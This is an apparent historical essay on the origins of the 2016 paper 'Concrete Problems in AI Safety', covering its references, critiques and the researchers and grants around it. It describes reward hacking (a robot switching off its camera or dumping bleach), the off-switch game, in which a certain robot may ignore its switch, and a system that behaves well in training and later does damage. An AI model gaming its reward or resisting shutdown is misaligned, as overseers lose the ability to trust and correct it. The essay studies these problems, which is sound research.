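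The designer may have written down the wrong objective, in which case the robot does harm even if it learns perfectly from unlimited data. Negative side effects occur when the objective leaves out something that matters. For example, a robot rewarded only for moving a box across the room will knock over a vase in its path. In reward hacking, the robot finds a way to score well that defeats the designer's purpose. If it earns reward for seeing no mess, it can switch off its camera.

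Or the designer may know the right objective but be unable to check it often. The real aim may be that the owner would be happy with the office if they inspected it for several hours. Nobody will do that after each of thousands of practice runs, so the robot has to learn from signs that are quicker to check. The paper calls this problem scalable oversight.

Finally, a robot with the right objective may still do harm because it has not learned enough. It might try pushing a wet mop into an electrical outlet to see what happens, which is a failure of safe exploration. It might also use harsh chemicals in an office because they worked well on a factory floor, which is a failure under distribution shift.

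Better learning should reduce accidents of this last kind, but it can make a wrong objective more dangerous, because a better learner is more likely to find the mistake in it.

Amodei and his co-authors found a sizable literature on safe exploration and distribution shift, and spent much of their sections on those problems reviewing it. They found less on side effects, reward hacking and, to a lesser extent, oversight, so there they mostly suggested ideas. Their explanation was that side effects are much more likely in a complicated environment, and that an agent may need to be quite capable to hack its reward dangerously. Olah wrote in his announcement that machine learning researchers had already thought quite a bit about most of the five problems. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) also acknowledged that many were not new.

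### Side effects

A designer can discourage an agent from breaking a vase by subtracting reward if it does. An office contains too many breakable things to list, so the paper considers penalizing change in general. The simplest version bases the penalty on how far the office is from its initial state.

Suppose the robot earns 10 points for carrying the box straight through the vase and 9 for going around it, and loses 2 points for every other object that ends up changed. The direct route is now worth 8 points, so the robot goes around. But it also loses 2 points for every mug someone carries to the kitchen. If three people are each about to take a mug there, the robot can avoid losing 6 points by locking the door.

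A better penalty compares the office with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still. The mugs would have gone anyway, so they no longer count. But standing still can be harmful too, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying something heavy may drop it.

The paper credits an informal version of the problem to Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. *The mathematics of reduced impact* (Armstrong, 2012) starts from a superintelligent machine that fills the universe with paperclips. Armstrong wanted to give such a machine a small goal, such as making a thousand paperclips, and have it leave the rest of the world roughly as it was.

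In his thought experiment, a first machine writes the code for a second and sends it down a wire. A random event occasionally erases the code on the way. The first machine therefore has two predictions to compare, one for a world with the second machine and one for a world without it. Let P₁(W) and P₀(W) be the probabilities it gives to a group of similar futures W in the two cases. One possible penalty is

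the sum over all groups W of |P₁(W) − P₀(W)|

In an example with only two groups of futures, ordinary and transformed, a transformed future has a probability of 0.1 percent without the second machine. The penalty adds the changes in the two groups' probabilities, so a modest design that raises the probability of a transformed future to 0.2 percent gets a penalty of 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002. A design that takes over the world with 90 percent probability gets 0.899 + 0.899 = 1.798. If a thousand paperclips are worth 1 and the penalty is multiplied by ten, the modest design scores 0.98 and the other about −17.

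The proposal depends on how the futures are grouped. Armstrong suggested grouping them by a huge number of measurements, from each country's GDP to the volume of sewage in each city, but admitted that a machine might take over the cosmos while keeping every measurement steady. A commenter imagined a machine whose answer to a harmless question makes someone sneeze. The sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have hit Florida, so the machine breaks out and wrecks Florida to bring the future back to what it would have been without the answer.

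Comparing the cleaning robot's actions with standing still applies the same idea to a far less powerful machine. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) kept the original purpose of stopping a powerful AI from changing the world extensively even if its goal was dangerous. Armstrong had thanked Paul Christiano for his help four years before Christiano co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, and MIRI's November 2014 research guide linked to *The mathematics of reduced impact*. As evidence of influence goes, these links make a good case that Armstrong's work was a root of this part of the 2016 agenda.

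Most of the other works cited on side effects offer tools, such as reachability analysis, planning methods that allow for errors in the model, and empowerment, a measure of how much an agent can control what happens next. Weld and Etzioni's "dont-disturb" conditions of 1994 are the closest earlier work on the problem and look like a precursor, but the paper mentions them only near the end, among earlier calls for work on safety.

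A penalty on change probably cannot work without some knowledge of what people value. Victoria Krakovna, who gave feedback on the 2016 paper and later studied such penalties, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that a measure of impact probably cannot be both useful and neutral about values. She mentioned Armstrong's example of emptying a bucket of water, which is a harmful side effect only if someone wanted the water. If she is right, solving the side-effects problem requires solving part of the alignment problem.

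### Reward hacking

Amodei and colleagues introduce reward hacking as a generalisation of wireheading (an agent interfering with the source of its own reward). They list wireheading and "environmental embedding" among the topics MIRI had studied. Environmental embedding means that some physical device must compute the reward, and the agent may be able to reach it. OpenAI put "reward hacking" and "wireheading" side by side in its list of the problems.

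In one of the cited works, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau give an agent a "delusion box" that lets it alter what it perceives. Standard reinforcement learning agents use the box to fake a high reward and neglect the world outside. The paper also cites Daniel Dewey on designing rewards and Yampolskiy on protecting a machine's utility function, which measures how good each outcome is.

The rest of the section draws on very different sources. Researchers used simulated evolution to design a circuit that would keep time, and got one that worked as a radio and picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. Goodhart's law, from economics, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If a cleaning robot is rewarded for using bleach, because clean offices tend to use more of it, the robot may pour the bleach down the drain. An advertising system that displays popular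 ads in larger type makes them even more popular, until clicks are a poor measure of which ads are useful.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists six ways reward hacking can happen, and its citations to people worried about superintelligence mostly appear under one of them, tampering with the reward. For learned rewards, it cites research on image classifiers by Szegedy, Goodfellow and their colleagues, because an agent could exploit errors in a learned reward much as an attacker exploits errors in a classifier.

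Amodei and his co-authors considered the objection that these cases have little in common and that each designer should simply choose a better objective. They replied that the failures have general causes that researchers could study, such as the agent's imperfect view of its goal. This argument is the paper's clearest example of two lines of work meeting, because it connects an idea about very capable machines to failures that engineers had already seen.

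### Oversight

The section on scalable oversight has no numbered reference to existential-risk research. Its main proposal is semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward only part of the time but still has to do well throughout. One suggested experiment is to show the agent its reward in a random 10 percent of practice runs of a simple balancing task and see whether it learns nearly as fast as usual.

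The cleaning robot could use its few detailed inspections to learn which easily observed signs are reliable. It might find that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the inspection score well, and later that visible dirt predicts that answer. It would also have a reason not to hide dirt under the rug, because the owner's pleased reaction would then no longer match the real score.

The methods cited come from ordinary machine learning, including a 1993 paper by Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton in which a high-level agent sets tasks for lower-level ones. But the discussion of semi-supervised learning draws heavily on an informal essay by Christiano, according to a footnote that links to his site on "AI control". He thought that people must learn to measure how well machines do what people want, even as those machines surpass human intelligence, according to the Future of Life Institute's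 *Supervising AI Growth*. A count of references misses the essay's influence because it is cited in a footnote.

### Exploration and changed data

On safe exploration, Amodei and his co-authors mostly summarise work in reinforcement learning and control theory. They note that designers usually program the system to avoid specific dangers, for example by making a helicopter climb whenever it gets too near the ground. This is enough when there are few dangers and the designers know them all. An agent running a power grid could fail in too many ways to list, so it needs a way to judge whether an action is dangerous without trying it, much as a person can learn about tigers from a book instead of buying a tiger.

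The section on distribution shift is the longest and has the widest range of sources. A model should often perform well on new data, and it should also detect when it is performing badly. Statisticians had found ways to detect poor performance under certain assumptions, even when nobody has labelled the new data.

Suppose three programs examine the same scans for tumours, and nobody knows the right answers. Let *a* be a program's rate of right answers minus its rate of wrong ones, so that a program that is right 90 percent of the time has a = 0.8. If the programs err independently, then for programs 1 and 2

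rate of agreement − rate of disagreement = a₁ × a₂

and likewise for the other pairs. Say that programs 1 and 2 agree on 74 percent of the scans, 1 and 3 on 66 percent, and 2 and 3 on 62 percent. The three differences are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so

a₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

If program 1 does better than chance, a₁ is 0.8 and the program is right about 90 percent of the time, an estimate that doesn't require a doctor to label any scans.

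For methods of this kind, the paper cites a 1979 article by the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene on the error rates of different observers. The weak point, as with Knight and Leveson's programs, is the assumption that errors are independent, because models trained on similar data could easily make the same errors.

Econometricians supplied other methods, some from the 1940s, that give sound estimates when a model describes only part of a process. Software engineering supplied the idea of a contract, a statement of what a component will do if its inputs meet stated conditions. Most learned models have an implicit contract that they will perform well if the training data and the data in use follow exactly the same distribution. Users can rarely confirm that they do, so the paper calls for models that work under weaker conditions.

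Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei were also continuing their own research here. Steinhardt had just written a paper with Percy Liang on estimating errors without labels, and Amodei had helped build a speech recogniser that coped better with new kinds of speech after training on many kinds. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses counterfactual reasoning, which it elsewhere attributes to MIRI, through the work of statisticians and computer scientists such as Jerzy Neyman, whose article dates from 1923, Donald Rubin and Judea Pearl.

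### A count of the references

In this comparison of the five problems, each numbered reference counts once for each problem whose section cites it. A work is an existential-risk source if its title or its authors' other work ties it to research on superintelligence or human extinction. Every other work is an engineering source, in a very wide sense that includes machine learning, statistics and economics.

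| Problem | Engineering sources | Existential-risk sources | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | 8, mainly on control, planning and reinforcement learning | 2 clear, 2 doubtful | Question mainly from existential-risk research |
| Reward hacking | 17, including evolved circuits, advertising and economics | 4 clear, 5 doubtful | Two lines of work joined |
| Scalable oversight | 10, all on machine learning | None numbered, but a footnote to Christiano | Methods from machine learning, motive partly long-term |
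| Safe exploration | 17, on reinforcement learning and control | None | Engineering |
| Distribution shift | 63, mostly on statistics, machine learning and econometrics | None | Engineering, in the wide sense |

Seven works appear in two sections, so there are 121 different references in total. Six are clearly existential-risk sources, and including the doubtful ones raises the count to 12, or about 10 percent. All 12 are among the 37 works cited on the two problems that come from a wrong objective. They make up about a third of those 37 works, or about a sixth if the doubtful ones are excluded.

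The doubtful works are two by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues on machines that learn what people want and accept being switched off, two by Tom Everitt and colleagues, one by Bill Hibbard, and one by Ring and Orseau. Hadfield-Menell worked at Berkeley with Russell, who had by then co-written the 2015 agenda, but his methods came from economics and robotics. The other researchers studied idealised general agents. Some people took up that subject because they feared such machines, and others just because they found them interesting.

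Classifying works by title and author is rough, and the list has mistakes. It includes the same article on advertising twice, under different numbers. It also cites a chapter on networks in a handbook of economic sociology as the source for a statistical method from econometrics, probably in place of a work by another author with the same surname.

A more serious problem is that the count measures how much literature Amodei and colleagues reviewed. Distribution shift accounts for more than half the references because there was more to review. A single post by Armstrong may have done more to shape the paper than twenty articles on statistical estimation. The count also leaves out the 49 works cited only elsewhere in the paper, including Bostrom's book, an essay by Yudkowsky and all five papers listed as MIRI's research. Amodei and colleagues say that some of MIRI's topics appear in their five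 problems, but they don't cite those five papers when they discuss the problems.

The paper's references also pose a difficulty for the engineering view. None of the 170 is to Leveson, Rushby or Varshney, and none is an accident investigation. The engineering in the paper comes mostly from people who designed learning algorithms and controllers, and very little comes from safety professionals.

### Work left at the edges

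The paper lists security, including attacks on models, under "related problems" rather than among its five main ones. It gives six references there, including Barreno's 2010 article on attacks against machine learning. The section on reward hacking also uses adversarial examples, but the danger it describes comes from the agent's own search for reward, not from an outside attacker. Anyone who now regards adversarial robustness as a founding subject of AI safety would therefore need to explain why the best-known founding agenda left attackers off its main list.

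The paper describes the engineers who verify aircraft systems as working in a related field that had paid little attention to modern machine learning, but it also draws on control theory. In its sections on side effects and distribution shift, it cites work on reachability by Claire Tomlin and other control theorists as a model for keeping a learner close to a policy already known to be safe. However, it only suggests exploring the method. The strongest evidence of influence would be an old method working in a new system, which the paper cannot provide because it reports no experiments of its own.

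### Real accidents

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) tested three of the five problems against real cases, leaving out reward hacking and distribution shift. The workshop paper's latest references are from 2020, so the cases predate the spread of chatbots.

Raji and Dobbe's example for safe exploration is companies that collect data by driving unfinished cars on public roads. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had failed to identify her as she crossed outside a crosswalk, and the operator was looking at a phone. They report that the National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber's managers could review how their operators behaved but rarely did, and blamed an "inadequate safety culture". They make a similar argument about the Tesla crash near Williston, where the driver could have taken over at any moment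 but did not.

For side effects, Raji and Dobbe describe the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations. Netflix released its customers' viewing records for the contest and was sued for exposing private information. Raji and Dobbe point out that companies sometimes know about such harm and accept it because it falls on other people. They add harms that occur before a model takes any action, such as collecting millions of photos of faces without consent or paying people badly to label disturbing images.

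Raji and Dobbe illustrate the problem of scalable oversight with an IBM Watson system meant to advise cancer doctors at a hospital in Houston, which spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy law barred the system from using patient records, so it learned from guidelines and journal articles. When regulators approved a new drug on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer, doctors revised their guidelines for lung cancer. Four cases were too few to change Watson's advice. The project closed before any doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on a patient. A Watson project on genetic data did better, and they conclude that some tasks suit machine learning and others may not.

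They argue from these cases that AI safety researchers concentrate on what a developer controls, such as the reward and the training conditions, while deployed systems fail through their interactions with operators, customers and managers. They say researchers should study mistakes in engineering practice, check their categories against real accidents, and consult the people a system affects, because a system can harm them even when it does exactly what its designer intended.

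Some of the cases fit the categories poorly. Netflix itself released the users' records, not its recommender. The Uber car was not trying out risky actions to see what would happen, and its failure to recognise a pedestrian outside a crosswalk looks more like distribution shift, which Raji and Dobbe did not examine. They could answer that they set out to show a bad fit, but it is hard to tell how much of it comes from the categories and how much from the choice of cases.

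Their criticism is still a problem for anyone who traces the agenda to safety engineering. An investigator in Leveson's tradition would have asked about the managers at Uber before the classifier. Amodei and colleagues approach accidents as a machine learning researcher would, starting from an imaginary robot with one designer, no employer and no regulator, and asking what is wrong with its objective or its training.

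The best defence of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is that it chose a narrow subject and said so. It says that good methods for limiting side effects would not replace extensive testing or careful thought about how each system might fail. It also expected machines to act with less and less human supervision, which makes their own behaviour more important. The operator in Tempe was the last protection against a mistake by the software, and people are bad at watching a machine that is usually right. A car that could detect unfamiliar situations and slow down would have depended less on her attention and on her managers'. Uber would still have needed better managers, but machine learning researchers were better placed to improve the car than the management.

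## Researchers who moved between reliability and long-term alignment, 2014 to 2019

If the merger view is right, the joint agendas should have authors from both groups, and some of those authors should have reached safety research without help from people worried about superintelligence. Readers can check this because MIRI, Open Philanthropy and GiveWell (the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew) published an unusual amount about whom they met and paid.

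### The authors of the 2016 agenda

On 27 October 2013, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser to discuss MIRI's strategy. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of GiveWell, had called the meeting. MIRI (2014) describes all three visitors as members of the effective altruism community.

Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at the time, and joined Baidu's speech recognition team about a year later. In 2016 he told Conn that his interest in safety grew out of failures such as those of speech recognisers. Those failures may well have shaped *Concrete Problems*, but he did not mention that he had been arguing with Yudkowsky about superintelligent machines before he worked on a speech recogniser.

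According to the transcript that MIRI released, Karnofsky opened the conversation by saying that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often complained to each other about MIRI's strategy. Yudkowsky described an AI that maximises the number of smiling faces instead of human happiness, and so fills the universe with smiling faces. Amodei and Steinhardt found failures of this kind implausible. By 2016 they had helped write "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which has a section on machines that score well on the wrong objective. Either they had changed their minds, or they thought such failures likely in an office robot but not on a cosmic scale.

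Amodei and Steinhardt also disagreed with Yudkowsky about how to interest academics. They thought a description in plain English was enough, because academics are trained to formalise a problem once they understand it. Yudkowsky expected that MIRI would have to solve at least half of each problem before handing it over. *Concrete Problems* later took the plain English approach.

MIRI (2014) also published a paraphrased conversation from January 2014 in which Steinhardt advised Muehlhauser on reaching other researchers. Steinhardt said he would talk about bad outcomes from poorly engineered systems and people's growing reliance on autonomous ones. Muehlhauser had already drafted a similar case, "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but said some people disliked it because it might lead researchers to work on things of little value. Steinhardt thought MIRI could make the basic case without having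 to persuade anyone of its "uncommon views about self-improving AGI".

This supports Krueger's claim that people used the language of ordinary safety to win a hearing for work on existential risk, since Steinhardt and Muehlhauser discussed doing almost exactly that a year before the open letter. But Steinhardt was not disguising his own opinion. He said he did not share all of MIRI's premises, and he considered the problem important without them. He also doubted that decision theory, one of MIRI's main subjects, was relevant. Muehlhauser had a stronger reason to treat the wording as a recruiting tool, because he still hoped to find people for MIRI's own research.

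Steinhardt had also worked on reliability before any of these meetings. In 2011 he and the MIT roboticist Russ Tedrake published *Finite-time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, which gives upper limits on the chance that a robot subject to random disturbances will fail within a given time. The method is a relative of the Lyapunov functions that Perkins and Barto used. In simplified form, it looks for a function B that is never negative and is at least 1 wherever the robot has failed. If the average value of B rises by at most *c* at each step, then

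probability of failure within N steps ≤ B(s₀) + cN

where s₀ is the starting state. To see why, stop each run when the robot fails. The average of B at the end is at most B(s₀) + cN, and every failed run contributes at least 1 to that average, so the fraction of failed runs cannot be larger. If B starts at 0.01 and rises by at most 0.0001 per step, the robot has at most a 6 percent chance of failing within 500 steps.

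*Concrete Problems* had at least one author who came from both control theory and the effective altruism community, and who could connect the two without a conference in 2015.

By 2015 Amodei and Steinhardt were advising the funder Open Philanthropy. Its *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* names them as scientific advisors and lists research areas they had highlighted, including learning values instead of coding them by hand, making systems robust to changes in context, and improving calibration (how closely a system's confidence matches how often it is right). All three appear in some form in *Concrete Problems*. Open Philanthropy was therefore getting much of its technical agenda from two of the paper's future authors, which makes it less likely that the funder dictated the paper to them.

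Karnofsky also interviewed Amodei, Steinhardt and Chris Olah in March and April 2015, for Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt*. Amodei was trying to lower the error rate of speech recognisers, which got about 30 percent of words wrong in noisy places and 6 to 7 percent in quiet ones. Olah was making pictures of what happens inside neural networks, and Steinhardt was studying statistical reasoning with limited computing power. Reducing risks from AI appears as a single item in a list of neglected goals. But Karnofsky was asking about machine learning in general, so the interview is weak evidence of what worried them, though it documents their daily work well.

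In June 2016, in a post recommending the new paper by Amodei and colleagues, Karnofsky wrote that four of its authors were "friends and technical advisors" of Open Philanthropy. He did not name them, but Amodei and Steinhardt were surely two of the four. Paul Christiano probably was another, because when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in March 2017, it disclosed that Amodei and Christiano were technical advisors who lived in the same house as Karnofsky.

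Christiano came to machine learning from alignment. He had won prizes for work on algorithms and had written with Yudkowsky by 2014. The Future of Life Institute granted him $50,000 to study systems whose behaviour depends on what a human operator would have done if consulted. In January 2017 he joined OpenAI, where he worked with large neural networks. There is less evidence about the other two authors. John Schulman had published influential reinforcement learning algorithms as a student of Pieter Abbeel at Berkeley, and Dan Mané built software at Google for inspecting how models train. If Olah was the fourth adviser, neither Schulman nor Mané had a recorded tie to Open Philanthropy.

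These documents show that *Concrete Problems* came from people who knew members of the existential-risk community, but not that this community supplied the paper's ideas. Friendship doesn't imply agreement, and these friends had disagreed with MIRI at length. We also know about the friendships only because Open Philanthropy disclosed them. Members of an aerospace engineering committee could be just as close without leaving any record.

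### The grants of 2015

The Future of Life Institute's first grant round was the largest test of whether donors worried about AI could attract outsiders with funding. Elon Musk had promised $10 million to the whole programme, compared with MIRI's 2014 revenue of about $1.2 million. Some 300 applicants asked for about $105 million in total.

The table groups by subject the awards listed in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). A few, such as a grant on explaining a system's decisions, could reasonably be placed in another group.

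| Subject | Grants | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's centre for AI strategy | 1 | $1,500,000 |
| Robustness, verification and security | 8 | $1,360,000 |
| Human values, machine ethics and oversight | 7 | $1,315,000 |
| Law, weapons, economics and professional ethics | 7 | $904,000 |
| Superintelligence, self-modifying machines and forecasting | 7 | $851,000 |
| Other technical work | 5 | $575,000 |
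| Teaching and training | 2 | $200,000 |

The awards add up to $6.7 million, though the institute gives the total as $7.1 million in the same report and as $6.5 million in its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. Bostrom's centre and the seven grants on superintelligence and related subjects received about 35 percent of the money, a minority on any of these totals.

Several recipients had worked on their problems for years. Daniel Weld received $200,000 for a project on planners that, as he put it, cannot tell good side effects from bad ones. He had added "dont-disturb" conditions to planners in 1994. André Platzer, who had verified part of ACAS X, received $200,000 for faster verification. Benjamin Rubinstein, who had studied attacks on learning systems with Tygar's group at Berkeley, received about $99,000 to evaluate the security of such systems. Brian Ziebart, who had published a method for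 classification under biased sampling in 2014, received about $134,000. By 2016 his group had published a related method for predicting quantities under covariate shift.

The new donors paid these researchers to continue earlier work on problems they had not taken from Bostrom. In its *2016 Annual Report*, the Future of Life Institute counts 43 peer-reviewed papers by its grantees and explains how the ones it lists help with safety. One analyses hash functions used in probabilistic inference, and its title would have fit in at a machine learning conference ten years earlier. The institute also helped to organise Steinhardt's 2016 workshop in New York and called it an AI safety workshop, although the workshop's title did not include that term.

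Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) shows how closely the funders and the researchers knew each other. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought the $6 million available from Musk for this round would not cover all the good proposals. Amodei helped its staff review first-round applications. Open Philanthropy disclosed that one applicant was a friend of several staff members and a paid scientific advisor. Steinhardt fits this description, though he received his $88,050 for a summer programme in "applied rationality and cognition", not for safety research.

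Open Philanthropy complained that deep learning was under-represented among the grant winners. It suspected this was partly because pressure to ask for less than $100,000 had put off some leading groups. It also thought some of the projects would have found money elsewhere. Looking back in 2017, it believed the round had led researchers in neighbouring fields to consider working on safety, but was unsure how large this effect was or how much credit the round deserved.

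### Professors who took up the question

Stuart Russell had studied rational decisions since the 1980s, and in the first edition of his textbook, in 1995, he asked what would happen if AI succeeded. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he recalls telling an audience at a London art gallery in 2013 that superintelligent AI might be the biggest event in humanity's future. When GiveWell interviewed him in February 2014, he was already on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Steinhardt took part in the interview.

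The grants can't explain Russell's move, which came before them, but they help explain how his concern became a research group. The Future of Life Institute gave him $342,727, its largest project grant, and in 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years for his Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, one of his doctoral students, was publishing in 2013 on how robots can plan long tasks in stages. In 2016 he wrote *The Off-Switch Game* with Anca Dragan, Abbeel and Russell. It addresses the same problem that had troubled Soares and his colleagues at MIRI.

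Suppose a robot could take an action worth U to a person, but does not know U. It thinks U is 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits, and the person switches it off exactly when U is negative, the result is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. In general,

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

so a robot that wants what the person wants has no reason to disable the switch. It has a positive reason to leave the switch alone only while it is unsure about U. A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting, and if the person sometimes presses the switch by mistake, it may do better to ignore them.

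This is a clear case of merging, in which a robotics student used the economics of information to answer a question raised by people who feared superintelligence. In related work on learning what people want, Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors acknowledged both the Future of Life Institute and DARPA, the American military research agency.

Control theorists at Berkeley also moved from reliability work to alignment. Jaime Fisac, who had used reachability analysis to keep a quadrotor from crashing while it learned, wrote *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* with Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and others in 2017. The paper treats the person as a teacher who chooses actions partly to show the robot a goal. Abbeel had worked with Moldovan on safe exploration before he helped write the off-switch paper.

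Thomas Dietterich's change of focus was smaller. He was a leading machine learning researcher who had already published on detecting anomalies, inputs unlike anything a system has seen before. GiveWell interviewed him about AI risk and safety research in April 2014 (GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014*), a year before he received $200,000 from the Future of Life Institute. In the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, he said he would use the grant to start work on "unknown unknowns", things that a system's designers have not anticipated. His system would rule out unsafe results before choosing the action with the highest expected value.

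In February 2016, Thomas Dietterich gave an address called *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He wanted robust systems because companies and governments were starting to use AI to drive cars, manage power grids, trade shares and control weapons. He described eight ideas already under study, including using causal models, combining several different models, and watching for anomalies.

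Another of the eight was to optimise a more cautious measure than the average. One such measure, conditional value at risk, is the average result in the worst cases, say the worst 10 percent. Suppose a drone policy earns 10 on 95 flights out of 100 and loses 60 on the other five, while a second policy always earns 6. The first has the better average, 6.5, but its ten worst flights (five losses of 60 and five gains of 10) average −25, so a cautious operator would choose the second.

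Dietterich later moved towards safety science. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), he drew on research into organisations that run dangerous technology with few accidents, and argued that in high-risk uses, people and AI together should work like such an organisation. He also wrote several papers on robustness and anomaly detection with Dan Hendrycks, then a young researcher. Dietterich took money from an existential-risk institute, but the direction of his research hardly changed.

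### DeepMind's division of the subject

DeepMind employed people from both backgrounds. Shane Legg, one of its founders, had long worried about superintelligence, and Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, joined its safety team in 2016. In September 2018 Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and the rest of the team published *Building safe artificial intelligence*, which divides technical AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh later built on this classification.

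Specification means defining what the system is for. Ortega and colleagues distinguish the ideal specification (what people want), the design specification (what they write down, such as a reward function) and the revealed specification (the goal inferred from the system's behaviour). A cleaning robot's owner may want a pleasant office, its designer may reward it for seeing no dirt, and the robot may avoid looking at the floor. A specification problem exists when the system's behaviour does not match the ideal specification.

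Robustness means that the system stays within safe limits despite disturbances. It covers changed data, adversarial inputs and unsafe exploration, and includes both avoiding errors and recovering from them. Assurance means that people can monitor and control the system while it runs, for example by inspecting how it reaches decisions or by switching it off.

Safety engineers would recognise the terms specification, robustness and assurance, but Ortega and colleagues used the last one more broadly. In a safety case, assurance is evidence that a system meets its requirements. Ortega and colleagues also included interruption and confinement, which Yampolskiy, MIRI and Bostrom's institute had worked on because they feared machines that might resist control. The scheme used engineering terms for problems from both traditions, which made it useful to both but a poor guide to where any one problem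 came from.

Pushmeet Kohli moved from Microsoft to DeepMind in 2017 and led a group on robustness and verification. He had worked on computer vision and on programs that write other programs. No published record links his move to concern about human extinction. In a 2019 interview with 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists, he described reliability as a core part of designing AI rather than a separate subject.

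In 2018, his group developed a method that made networks easier to check. Calculating each unit's range of values, as in the earlier example with two units, is quick but often too crude to prove anything. Sven Gowal, Kohli and their colleagues included the calculated ranges in the training objective, so the network learned parameters for which this calculation could prove useful limits.

Jonathan Uesato, Kohli and others also worked on the old problem that testing usually misses rare failures. Suppose an agent crashes once in 100,000 drives, always in a situation that arises once in 1,000 drives. If testers use only that situation, they will see a crash about once in 100 tests, and can divide that rate by 1,000 to get the true one. To find such situations, the group studied versions of the agent from earlier in training, which fail more often and in related ways. This can miss a failure that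 only the finished agent has. The method came from research on estimating the probability of rare events, which is much closer to the concerns of Butler and Finelli than to Bostrom's.

### Adversarial examples between two laboratories

Ian Goodfellow joined OpenAI in 2016, about fifteen months after the panda paper first appeared. In February 2017 he, Abbeel and four others wrote on the company's blog that adversarial examples were worth studying partly because they were "a concrete problem in AI safety" that researchers could address in the short term. The wording echoes "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, although that paper's main list of problems did not include attackers. Goodfellow's research had not changed much, but he now had a new reason for it. He returned to Google in March 2017 and went to Apple in 2019.

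Tom Brown went from alignment to robustness. At OpenAI he worked with Christiano and Amodei on *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which people compared pairs of short video clips and a model learned a reward from their choices. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. By the end of that year Brown was at Google, where he, Mané and Justin Gilmer published a design for a printable sticker that could make an image classifier mistake a banana for a toaster. He soon went back to OpenAI. Catherine Olsson also went from OpenAI to Google, where she worked on tools for finding errors in neural networks. In 2019 she moved to Open Philanthropy to help choose which AI safety research to fund.

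In September 2018 Brown, Olsson, Christiano, Goodfellow, Nicholas Carlini and Chiyuan Zhang announced a contest called *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*. Defenders would submit a program that told birds from bicycles. Attackers could submit any picture that human judges agreed plainly showed one or the other. The contest set no limit on how far a picture could differ from an ordinary one, which answered part of the complaint Gilmer and his colleagues had made two months earlier.

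A program in the contest could decline to answer when unsure, but it had to answer for at least 80 percent of a hidden set of ordinary pictures. A single confident mistake would defeat it, and a defender would win if their program went undefeated for 90 days. This standard is far stricter than average accuracy, because an attacker with time to try several million pictures would probably beat a program that made one confident mistake in a million. Programs had to survive a set of known attacks in a warm-up stage before the organisers would open the contest for prizes.

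The organisers had different reasons to want such a program. Carlini came from computer security. Christiano had explained his reason in a February 2018 essay, *Techniques for Optimizing Worst-Case Performance*. He feared that a powerful system could behave well throughout training and then do irreversible damage in some rare situation, and he hoped that adversarial training, verification and better ways to see inside networks would prevent this. His essay is strong evidence that robustness research influenced alignment research, because he took up particular existing methods for a stated purpose. Most of the people who invented those methods had not been thinking about superintelligence.

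### Who crossed and who did not

The table lists the best-documented moves. The last column includes employers because a salary, like a grant, can support a researcher's change of subject.

| Person | Earlier work | Move | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Biophysics, then speech recognition | Met MIRI in 2013; wrote on accidents in 2016 | Google, OpenAI |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Control theory, statistics | Met MIRI in 2013; wrote on both kinds of risk in 2015 | Mainly public and private fellowships |
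| Paul Christiano | Algorithms, then alignment | Into machine learning, 2016 to 2017 | Future of Life Institute, OpenAI |
| Stuart Russell | Rational agents | Into alignment, by 2014 | Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Robot planning | Into alignment, 2016 | Future of Life Institute, DARPA |
| Thomas Dietterich | Machine learning, anomaly detection | Into AI safety, 2015, with little change of subject | Future of Life Institute |
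| Daniel Weld | Safe planning, 1994 | Back to side effects, 2015 | Future of Life Institute |
| Pushmeet Kohli | Computer vision, program synthesis | Into robustness and verification, 2017 | DeepMind |
| Ian Goodfellow | Deep learning, adversarial examples | Described his work as AI safety, 2017 | OpenAI, Google |
| Tom Brown | Learning from human preferences | Into robustness in 2017, then back to OpenAI | OpenAI, Google |
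| Catherine Olsson | Software for AI research | Into robustness, then grant-making in 2019 | OpenAI, Google, Open Philanthropy |

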